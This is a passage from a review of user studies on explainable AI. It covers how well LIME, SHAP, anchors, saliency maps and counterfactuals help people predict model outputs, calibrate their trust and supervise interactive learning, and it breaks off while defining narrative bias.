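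In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether people could predict a model's output on inputs other than the explained ones. Several earlier studies had used the same inputs for explanation and testing, which can make the test trivial because a LIME explanation displays the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of inputs on which the model was right and wrong, so that knowing the correct answers would not help, and measured how well participants predicted the model before seeing any explanations.

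Hase and Bansal ran two kinds of test. In forward simulation, participants study explanations of some inputs and predict the model's outputs for different inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict the output for an edited version of that input. The forward test therefore measures whether people can use explanations on other inputs in general, while the counterfactual test covers only inputs close to the explained one.

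### Predicting only when an explanation applies

In the anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues had already reported a user study in which people who saw anchors predicted the model's behavior on new inputs with higher precision and much less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none. They measured human precision, the share of correct predictions among the inputs for which a person feels confident about what the model will do. The result fits their criticism that linear explanations leave readers to judge where the explanations apply and require them to add up weights.

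Hase and Bansal objected that this measure favours very narrow explanations, because people can skip the inputs that an explanation doesn't cover. In their own tests, participants had to predict every output.

The age model shows how much this choice can matter. An officer with the anchor "under 35, therefore refused" can predict the model's decision for 30 percent of applicants aged 20 to 70, and she is always right about them. If she must also predict the rest and tosses a coin, her overall accuracy is 65 percent. An officer who extends "each year adds one point" to everybody is right 70 percent of the time. The anchor therefore gives higher precision (100 percent against 70) but lower accuracy when officers have to predict every case.

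Both measures are reasonable, but they suit different situations. An anchor helps an officer who can pass difficult applications to a colleague, because it shows her which ones she can't predict. It is much less useful to someone who must form a view of every output.

### Text and tables

Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The two tasks were to predict how a neural network would judge the sentiment of film review excerpts and whether a network would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year.

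In the forward test, each participant studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Participants then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal tested LIME, anchors and three methods of their own. The decision-boundary method showed a series of small edits that led to a different output, the prototype method compared the input with a typical case that the model had learned, and the composite method combined the other four. The prototypes come from a specially built model, so the prototype method doesn't explain an existing one.

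Without explanations, accuracy averaged 69.7 percent on the forward tests and 63.1 percent on the counterfactual tests. The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Different inputs (forward) | Edited versions of the explained input (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
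| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the prototype's gain on edited inputs is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same predictions by type of data, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points, plus or minus 8.8, and no method reliably helped with film reviews. In total, two of the 20 comparisons are significant, and chance alone would produce about one if none of the methods worked. But the intervals are so wide that the study could easily have missed a real gain of five points.

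Across the five methods, the average change was 0.2 points on different inputs and 6.1 points on edited ones. This pattern is expected if people learn something from a local explanation about how the model behaves near the explained input and very little about how it behaves elsewhere, but given the intervals, it could be chance. All participants saw explanations the second time they studied the examples, so some of the improvement might also come from studying the examples twice.

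Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped on the counterfactual tests. The composite was among the best rated, although it did not clearly improve predictions on either kind of data. Chen and colleagues' annotators also could not tell which of a language model's stated reasons were precise.

### Heat maps of photographs

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested such maps on 64 people with technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether a neural network that recognises 20 kinds of object would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs.

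For each new photograph, participants could study 12 similar photographs with the network's outputs. The network had correctly reported the animal in six of them, missed it in three, and wrongly reported it in three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph.

People with maps predicted 60.7 percent of the outputs correctly, and people without them 55.1 percent (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct prediction per person. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Participants were about equally confident with and without maps.

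Most of the participants' mistakes came from expecting the network to be right. They predicted a correct output in 67 percent of cases, but the network was correct on only six of the 14 photographs. Their predictions were 79.4 percent accurate for those six, 46.9 percent accurate when the network reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7 percent accurate when it missed an animal that was.

In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give different scores for the network's errors, 49.2 and 43.8 percent. All the numbers are consistent if this second pair covers only the participants with maps. People without maps would then have scored about 45 and 30 percent, and nearly all the benefit of the maps would have come from photographs that the network got wrong, where it is most valuable. But this is a reconstruction, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support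 conclusions about separate kinds of output, partly because it included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed features they thought the network responded to, 84 percent of those named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55 percent for people without maps. But a person who knows that the legs mattered in one photograph of a horse still has to work out whether they will matter in another, where the horse is smaller or facing the camera, and how far the score would fall if a fence hid them. Maps also can't highlight brightness or contrast, because these belong to the whole image, so maps may draw attention away from properties that do affect the output.

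### Explaining the model's mistakes

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP and varied which instances were explained. The 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science; 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. The model was a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes using five features. Jalali and colleagues replaced feature names such as "crime rate" with F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about crime and house prices instead of the explanations.

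Participants studied three homes with explanations, one from each class, and then predicted the model's output for two homes that it misclassified. Participants who saw LIME explanations got 20 of 48 predictions right (42 percent), and those who saw SHAP explanations got 15 of 44 right (34 percent). Random guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time. The difference between the two methods was not significant.

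Participants then studied explanations that included misclassified homes and counterfactual examples, all close to the boundary between classes, and answered again. They were right in 31 of 48 predictions with LIME (65 percent) and 23 of 44 with SHAP (52 percent). People predicted the model's mistakes better after seeing explanations of similar mistakes, which the first set lacked, as they should if the coverage gap had narrowed. However, the two test homes were the same both times and no group went without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from seeing more of the model's outputs.

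Interviews showed why participants had trouble applying one home's explanation to another. LIME's explanation for one low-priced home cited an F1 value between 0.26 and 0.36, while its explanation for another cited a value below 0.26. Participants found this inconsistent, although each range described the model near a different home. Each home's SHAP chart also had its own scale, so a long bar in one chart could represent a smaller contribution than a short bar in the next. About three quarters of participants thought the first set of explanations was not enough to predict the output for a new home.

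Participants were also unreliable judges of their own performance. In an earlier task, they answered questions about how each feature affected the output for two other homes. Of the 20 people Jalali and colleagues asked, 15 found the first home harder, and one of those 15 described the second as clear. But none of the 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

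People often believe they understand how something works until they try to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of devices and natural phenomena, and lowered their ratings after writing an explanation or answering questions.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP explanations. A moderator supervised 40 participants by video in one study, and 107 took part online on their own in another. Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan applications with a model's estimate of each applicant's default risk, and colours showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the estimate. They could also load other applications, or make one up and see the model's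 output for it.

Participants then described in writing how the model worked, took a prediction test, and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing outputs without explanations | not measured | 4.33 |
| After seeing SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
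| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's risk estimate would fall in, and two asked which of three applications the model would rate the most or least risky. Supervised participants averaged 2.85 correct answers and online participants 2.66. Guessing would average 1.86, so participants had learned only a little about the model.

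Taking the test did not lower participants' ratings of their own understanding, but seeing their results did. The online participants then rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. Writing a description made supervised participants more cautious, but it had no significant effect on people working alone, who spent less time on it. A loan officer may never learn which outputs she would have predicted wrongly, so nothing would prompt her to lower her own rating.

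The fall in the ratings is hard to interpret precisely. A person who gave a rating of 4 thought she understood the relative importance of the features, and she could be right about this but still choose the wrong range for an estimate. A poor result on a difficult test might also make people underrate what they know. Since everyone saw explanations before the test, the study can't separate the effect of SHAP from the overconfidence people would have had anyway. The online participants already rated themselves at 4.33 without any explanations.

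Six of the supervised participants thought aloud while they worked, which gives some idea of how people form a picture of a whole model. One decided that credit history affected the estimate independently of everything else, then came across an application that contradicted this. Participants tended to remember surprising cases as simple rules. One remembered, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. Such rules could leave out another feature that had mattered, such as gender. Some participants had trouble deciding whether an unusual case was an exception or a sign of a wider pattern. Others assumed that a feature always pushed the estimate in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Anyone who assumes this about the age model will expect the score to keep rising after 45.

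*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) included a group without explanations. John-Mathews asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them credit, and divided them into four groups of 100. The other three groups received Shapley values, two counterfactuals about the size and length of the loan, or the full scoring rule of a simple model. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they could predict the algorithm's output for another application, then answered two prediction questions, such as what would happen if the bank had approved more of their past applications.

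| | No explanation | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated ability to predict other outputs (1 to 7) | 3.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Correct predictions (out of 2) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values and counterfactuals both made people feel significantly more able to predict the model's other outputs, but Shapley values did not improve their predictions and counterfactuals made them worse. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew people's attention to the two features they could change and away from the rest.

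The same explanations did help people answer questions about what the explanations described. Shapley values raised the score from 1.06 to 1.52 on two questions about which features had counted for or against the applicant. Counterfactuals raised the score from 0.49 to 1.05 on how to change the loan request.

John-Mathews calls these results preliminary. They come from one refused application and two questions about other cases. The correct answer to one question was that owning life insurance would lower the chance of approval, which few people would guess. The harm from counterfactuals in particular needs to be confirmed on more cases. The gap between what people felt and what they could do is more credible, because Chromik and colleagues found something similar with a longer test.

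### Reading a single case as a rule

To predict well, people also need to recognise when an explanation gives them no basis for an answer. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted the risk of chronic disease and were simple enough to explain exactly, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused any misreading.

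Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false, or impossible to infer. Each explanation gave enough information to judge only one of its two statements. For example, one explanation charted how a person's predicted risk would change if two of her seven measurements varied and the others stayed the same. Participants could tell from the chart whether a higher glucose level would change her result. They couldn't tell whether those two measurements were the most influential of the seven, so the correct response to that statement was "impossible to infer."

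| Explanation | What it describes | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of two features | one person | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance of each feature | whole model | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | one person | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients of a regression that Xuan and colleagues report. They conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the easiest to over-read. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because people over-read the model itself, which they found hard to understand, about as often as they over-read the chart. The only significant difference on the open statements is that people did better with counterfactuals. People who understood more of the explanations' content were not significantly better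 or worse at noticing what was missing. The safer conclusion is that understanding an explanation doesn't protect people from over-reading it.

On the open statements, people who gave a wrong answer were more confident than people who realised they couldn't tell. This difference was significant only for feature importance and the model itself, which both describe the whole model, so this result adds little to the evidence that local explanations make people overconfident.

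Participants may also have made some of the errors simply because people taking surveys usually expect every question to have an answer. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four, and they may have avoided it whatever the explanation contained. The same habit could mislead a loan officer, who also has to decide on every application.

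All these experiments are consistent with people reading a local explanation, which is true of one case, as a general rule because it doesn't state which other cases it covers. "Each year adds one point" reads the same whether it applies to one applicant, everyone under 45, or the whole population. Readers have to work out the range themselves, and participants in the think-aloud study by Chromik and colleagues did this from a few memorable cases and their prior beliefs.

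This account is plausible, but none of these studies tested it on its own. A clean test would give two groups the same explanation and tell only one group where it stops holding. The comparison of anchors with LIME comes closest, but an anchor is a rule and also has a clear boundary, while a linear explanation has neither feature. Either difference could explain why anchors helped.

### When local explanations improve prediction

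LIME helped people predict the model on the income data but not on film reviews, probably because every row of a table has the same few features. Someone who learns how marriage affects one prediction can at least check whether the next person is married, but a word that mattered in one review may not appear in another, or may appear after "not".

Closeness to the explained inputs also seems to help. The prototype method improved predictions only for edited versions of the explained input, and Alqaraawi and colleagues got their small gain after choosing, for each test photograph, the examples that the network represented most similarly. In practice, nobody chooses a supervisor's explanations to resemble the next case she must judge. LIME's gain on the income data is the main exception, since it combines both kinds of test, and Hase and Bansal report that LIME helped on each.

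Most recent tests are of language models, and many also use language models as participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that controlled studies with people are hard to scale. It also cites 2025 work on longer generated answers, in which explanations helped more on tasks that required a skill than on those that required knowledge. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare feature attributions put into words with reasons the model generates itself. The clearest positive result still comes from Mayne and colleagues, whose predictors were all language models. They mention a concurrent study by Hong and Roth that also had positive results, in a single subject area.

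*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* is closer to the older experiments because it tests both people and language models, before and after they see the explanations. Such comparisons matter. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model standing in for a person can correctly predict another model's answer without using the explanation, just because it would have given the same answer.

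Measuring accuracy without explanations first, as Mayne and colleagues did, removes much of this problem. But if explanations make a language model's predictions more accurate, that shows only that they contain usable information. People may not be able to extract it. One of Jalali and colleagues' participants found the many bars and numbers in the SHAP charts demanding and tiring, even though the charts described a model with just five features.

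## Experiments on trust and reliance

Someone who can't predict a model's outputs may still have to decide how much to rely on it. Experiments on this decision measure three things. Stated trust is what people report on a rating scale. Willingness to deploy is whether they would use a model, or which of two models they would choose. Reliance is whether they accept or overrule individual outputs.

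To judge reliance, researchers need to know how often people accept the model's output when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. People with calibrated trust accept right outputs much more often than wrong ones. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by ten points, people are accepting more outputs but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

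### Too much trust and too little

People with a wrong picture of a model can trust it too much when it fails on cases for which they have seen no explanation, as with the officer at the university branch. A sensible-looking explanation can also raise trust when the output it explains is wrong. In one example from the LIME paper, an image classifier gave a photograph of an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". LIME's explanation highlighted the fretboard, and Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that this enhances trust in the classifier because it shows that the mistake was not unreasonable. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recalls an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an explanation method gave almost the same account of a dog photograph for the label "flute" as for the label "husky".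 Someone who saw only the husky explanation could easily find it convincing.

The same mistakes can also make people trust a model too little. Suppose the first explanation an officer sees is for a 60-year-old and correctly shows that each further year takes off a point. If she concludes that the model penalises age throughout, she will start overruling sound scores for applicants under 45. Afroogh and colleagues also cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people lost trust in a system after seeing even minor errors, however well the errors were explained. According to Teso and colleagues, people who don't understand an explanation may distrust the system without good reason.

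Under-reliance has other causes. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted.

A change in average trust is hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the model is on the same cases. When an explanation lowers trust, people may be doubting a good model or recognizing a bad one.

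### The husky and wolf experiment

The main evidence that local explanations can expose a bad model comes from the 2016 LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf picture had snow in the background and no husky picture did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

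The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs but no explanations. The classifier labeled eight correctly and got two wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers to see who had mentioned snow or the background.

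| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students find the flaw. The fall in trust is less certain, because the counts don't show how many students changed their minds in each direction. If seven stopped trusting the classifier and none started, chance would rarely produce this result (p = 0.016 on a sign test). If ten stopped and three started, p would be 0.09. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Explanations might also have reduced trust in a sound classifier, but the experiment didn't test this.

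The result also depended on the flaw appearing in the chosen images. The flaw determined every prediction, so almost any ten photographs would have revealed it, and Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately included both kinds of mistake. LIME could highlight the snow because it fills a visible part of the picture, and people can easily tell that snow is not part of a wolf.

Suppose instead that the classifier had relied on snow in photographs taken at dusk and on the animal in photographs taken in daylight. Explanations of ten daytime photographs would have faithfully highlighted the animals' heads and coats. The students would probably have trusted the classifier more, with no way to discover that it relied on snow at dusk.

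In another experiment, closer to a decision about deployment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online to compare two versions of the classifier that sorted posts into Christianity and atheism. The original had learned from irrelevant words such as "Posting", while the other was trained on data with many of those words removed. The original was more accurate on held-out posts from the same collection (94.0 percent, against 88.6 percent for the other version), but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects, which gave a better idea of real use (57.3 percent against 69.0 percent).

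Each person saw explanations of six posts, each explanation showing up to six words, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. People were good at picking the second classifier, even though its held-out accuracy was lower. They did much better when an algorithm chose posts that covered many of the important words than when the posts were chosen at random.

This is direct evidence that the choice of explained instances affects trust in a model. But the flaw was again common. "Posting" alone appears in 22 percent of the training examples, so a random sample of six would include it about 77 percent of the time. Participants also only had to choose the better of two models, so a person could choose correctly and still expect far more than 69 percent accuracy from the chosen model.

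### Practitioners and first impressions

The students in the husky experiment had enough training to recognise a spurious pattern, but expertise doesn't always protect people from trusting explanations too much. Afroogh and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who showed that people can misunderstand, misuse or over-trust tools such as SHAP and InterpretML, a toolkit for building and displaying interpretable models. They add that even trained professionals may misread the charts or fail to recognise how little they can conclude from them. Afroogh and colleagues are arguing in a position paper that expert verification should replace explanations for users, so they have an interest in stressing such failures.

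Practitioners' trust influences which models other people use. Afroogh and colleagues note that machine-learning experts who find an explanation useful, rightly or wrongly, become more confident about releasing the model.

The order in which people see a model's strengths and weaknesses may also matter. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Nourani and colleagues as evidence that early cues can shape how a person later understands and relies on a model. The 2021 paper is about anchoring bias, the tendency to hold on to a first impression.

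A person who weighs ten explained cases equally should reach the same view of the model whatever order she reads them in. Suppose two officers read the same ten explanations, one starting with the model's successes and the other with its failures, and the first then relies on the model more. Since both have the same evidence, at least one of them must be relying on the model too much or too little. A representative set of explanations may therefore still mislead if the first few all come from one kind of applicant, which can happen at a real branch because the order depends on who happens to apply.

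### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may also treat an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Afroogh and colleagues present as a finding of an earlier experiment that people interpret explanations as "a general signal of competence". The quotation comes from the introduction of *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), where it describes the results of other studies. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) treats the same idea as a hypothesis from an earlier study.

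Buçinca and colleagues' own experiment could not have tested the claim. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group worked alone. The other five received suggestions from a simulated AI, always with an explanation that estimated how much each substitution would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Since no group received suggestions without explanations, the experiment can't show what adding an explanation does.

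Buçinca and colleagues compared five ways of presenting an AI's suggestions and explanations. Two groups saw both immediately, and one of these groups also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. The other three groups were given "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice. One group had to click to see the suggestion, another had to decide first and could then revise, and the third had to wait 30 seconds.

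The forcing functions reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and they helped people who enjoy demanding mental work most. People overrelied less with the designs they found harder, liked less and trusted less. A survey of stated trust would therefore have favoured the designs that led to more overreliance.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence closer to the competence claim. People worked on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

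Some earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal and colleagues observe that these improvements appeared only when the AI was more accurate than both the human and the best team. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let $h$ be a person's accuracy alone and $a$ the AI's, and suppose she gives way in a share $d$ of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. Giving way helps when only the AI is right and hurts when only she is right, and the difference between the frequencies of these two cases is $a-h$. Her accuracy with the AI's help is therefore

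$$h+d\,(a-h)$$

If a user is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, accepting the AI's answer in half of their disagreements gives her an accuracy of 80 percent. An explanation that persuades her to accept it in three quarters of them raises her accuracy to 85 percent, even though she is no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. If she and the AI are equally accurate, accepting its answer more often does not change her accuracy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) similarly argues that the gains in earlier studies could reflect either better understanding or blind trust in a more accurate AI.

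Explanations could still increase acceptance through their content, because a list of reasons may persuade people even when the output is wrong. The best evidence against this comes from experiments with meaningless explanations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes* reports an earlier study in which people followed recommendations more often when these came with examples or feature attributions, even if the content was random. Afroogh and colleagues cite another study in which genuine and placebo explanations produced comparable trust. These results could occur if people ignored the content, but also if they read it carefully and couldn't tell that it was meaningless.

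The effect can also depend on the kind of explanation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measured how often people switched from a wrong first answer when the AI's advice was right, and how often they kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong. Explanations that included examples raised the rate of switching to right advice by 0.3 to 32.9 percent compared with feature attributions. They lowered the rate of keeping a right answer by 1.0 to 24.6 percent compared with no explanation. The ranges are wide, but both results are consistent with examples drawing people towards the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

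*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that adding textual or visual explanations did not significantly change how well people distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

Together, these studies support the claim that explanations often increase acceptance of wrong outputs as well as right ones. A plausible interpretation is that people read explanations as a sign of competence. If so, the trust that an explanation creates isn't limited to cases near the one explained. An officer who trusts a system because it can explain itself has the same reason to trust its score for a 65-year-old as for a 30-year-old.

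### Telling people about a model's limitations

Ventura and colleagues tested whether an explicit warning would help. They recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge a classifier that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. Each person saw 15 cases, each with a photograph, a melanoma score, a score for the reliability of the prediction, and a saliency map with an outline drawn by experts. After each case, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate it was. The participants with the most accurate estimates earned a bonus.

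Before seeing the cases, five groups received different introductions. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change both the prediction and the explanation. Ventura and colleagues predicted that the fifth group's trust would be the best calibrated and that everyone's calibration would improve with experience. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and six indicators of the classifier's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person saw.

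Telling people about the limitation did not make them more cautious. Average trust was about 73 in the fifth group and 67 in the group without examples. Ventura and colleagues count their first prediction as partly confirmed because calibration of trust differed between the two groups on three of the six indicators after they controlled for other differences between participants, though they call the differences inconsistent. The six extra points are an improvement if trust is compared with a classifier accuracy of 80 percent, but not if it is compared with an accuracy of 60 percent.

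Much of the increase in trust may come from seeing examples rather than from the warning. The fifth group received everything the fourth did plus the warning, so comparing the two groups isolates the warning's effect. Average trust was about 71 in the fourth group and 73 in the fifth, which is not a significant difference.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence for their second hypothesis, that calibration would improve over the 15 cases. But this was a weak test, because participants never learned which predictions were right. The researchers also could not fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed over time.

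The set of 15 cases that participants happened to see explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, compared with about 3 percent for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues interpret this as people noticing how good the predictions were, but much of the effect could come from how calibration was measured. If everyone gave every case a trust rating of 70, the gap between their ratings and the classifier's accuracy would still vary from set to set, because the accuracy varies. The set explained only 6.4 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

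Averages also don't show whether users can tell which predictions to trust, which is the kind of calibration they need most. Someone who rates every case 70 matches a classifier that is right 70 percent of the time without knowing which predictions to check. The warning couldn't help with that either. It implied that an explanation might fail even for a slightly rotated copy of the same photograph, but it didn't identify the kinds of mole the classifier gets wrong. A lender's warning that its scores become unreliable for applicants over 45 would be more useful, because a loan officer could tell which applicants it covers.

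### Outputs without an explanation

Most of these experiments vary whether people see an explanation of a model's output, or what kind they see, and then record how they treat that same output. They can show that explanations make people accept more outputs, but not how far that trust extends to outputs without explanations.

In the husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked students about the model's performance in the real world but did not specify which photographs they would have to rely on it for. Their comparison of newsgroup classifiers comes closer to testing trust away from the explained instances, since they judged people's choices by accuracy on web pages from outside the explained collection. But they did not vary how different the web pages were from the explained posts.

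A direct test would show one group of officers explanations of the model's scores only for applicants under 45, and show another group explanations for applicants of all ages. It would then record how often each group accepts unexplained scores for applicants aged 50, 60 and 70. If the first group accepted scores as often for applicants aged 70 as for those aged 40, its members would be trusting the model at ages for which they had seen no explanations.

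### Rejecting bad models and trusting good ones

Teso and colleagues conclude that user studies support the idea that explanations help people withdraw trust from misbehaving models, but that there is less evidence that explanations build trust in models that deserve it. They cite no particular study for this comparison. The husky and newsgroup experiments are consistent with the claim about withdrawing trust, but people find it much harder to reject individual wrong outputs. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That figure alone doesn't show how much the biased predictions would have lowered accuracy without explanations.

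There are exceptions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* argues that people rely less on wrong outputs when they use the explanation to check the prediction. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites research in which explanations improved people's decisions about when to delegate a task to an AI, provided the explanations made clear how human and model reasoning differed.

A few sensible explanations can't rule out faults on other inputs. Teso and colleagues also point out that participants in some studies trusted the AI too much from the start, which makes any further effect of explanations harder to see. The experiments with random content suggest that raising trust is easy, but they don't show that the added trust goes to the models, or the kinds of input, that deserve it.

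## Simulations of supervision through local explanations

In most of the experiments so far, people only read the explanations and gave a judgement. In interactive learning, people also correct the model, so a poor choice of explained instances can harm the model as well as their trust in it. Researchers have mostly studied this with simulated supervisors, programs that respond in a person's place.

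### Explanatory active learning

Active learning is a way to train a model when labels are expensive. An algorithm starts with a few labelled instances and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It repeatedly selects an instance whose label should be informative, usually one about which the model is uncertain, and asks a person to label it. In the ordinary version, that person learns nothing about the model. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, added explanations. Each round of their method, CAIPI, has four steps:

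1. The algorithm selects an unlabelled instance, called the query.
2. The current model predicts the query's label, and LIME explains the prediction.
3. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right, she marks any features that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.
4. The algorithm converts her marks into extra training examples and retrains the model.

If the model correctly labels a photograph "wolf" but the explanation highlights the snow, the person marks the snow as irrelevant. CAIPI then makes several copies of the photograph, still labeled "wolf", with random content in place of the snow, so a model that fits the copies has to rely on something other than the snow.

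Teso and Kersting tested these corrections on photographs of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the label in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, a neural network was 98 percent accurate on the training images and 48 percent accurate on the test images. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised test accuracy to 82 percent, and adding five raised it to 86 percent. A program supplied the corrections and always marked the whole patch.

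Seventeen students also followed a recorded training session of five rounds, seeing the same images and predictions three times. Without explanations, 35 percent believed that the system had learned the correct rule. The share was 65 percent when the explanations settled on the correct rule and 12 percent when they did not. These students judged a whole model from five explained queries, which is reasonable only if the model's behaviour on those queries is representative of its behaviour elsewhere.

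### Unknown unknowns

Selecting uncertain instances makes good use of a person's time but misses confident mistakes. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) distinguishes known unknowns, which are mistakes a model makes with low confidence, from unknown unknowns, which it makes with high confidence. Unknown unknowns can arise when the training data don't represent the inputs the model receives in use. In the paper's example, a model confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

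Suppose a lender uses active learning to predict which applicants will repay. A common rule selects the instance for which the two possible outcomes have the most nearly equal probabilities:

$$x_{\text{query}}=\underset{x}{\arg\min}\;\bigl|\,p(\text{repay}\mid x)-p(\text{default}\mid x)\,\bigr|$$

If the current model gives a 35-year-old a 50 percent chance of repaying, the difference between his probabilities of repaying and defaulting is zero. For a 65-year-old with a 5 percent chance of repaying, the difference is 0.9. The rule selects the 35-year-old, even if most 65-year-olds repay. His label refines the model around age 35 but barely changes its predictions for older applicants, so the next query is likely to be another applicant of about that age. The loan officer sees the model improve from round to round, and every explanation she reads may be correct, but the selection rule has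 created a gap in coverage among older applicants.

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso identified this problem in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*. They call the sequence of predictions and explanations that a user sees the "narrative", and define narrative bias after $T$ rounds as

$$\mathrm{NB}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(x_t)-R_T,\qquad R_T=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\bigl[L_T(x)\bigr]$$

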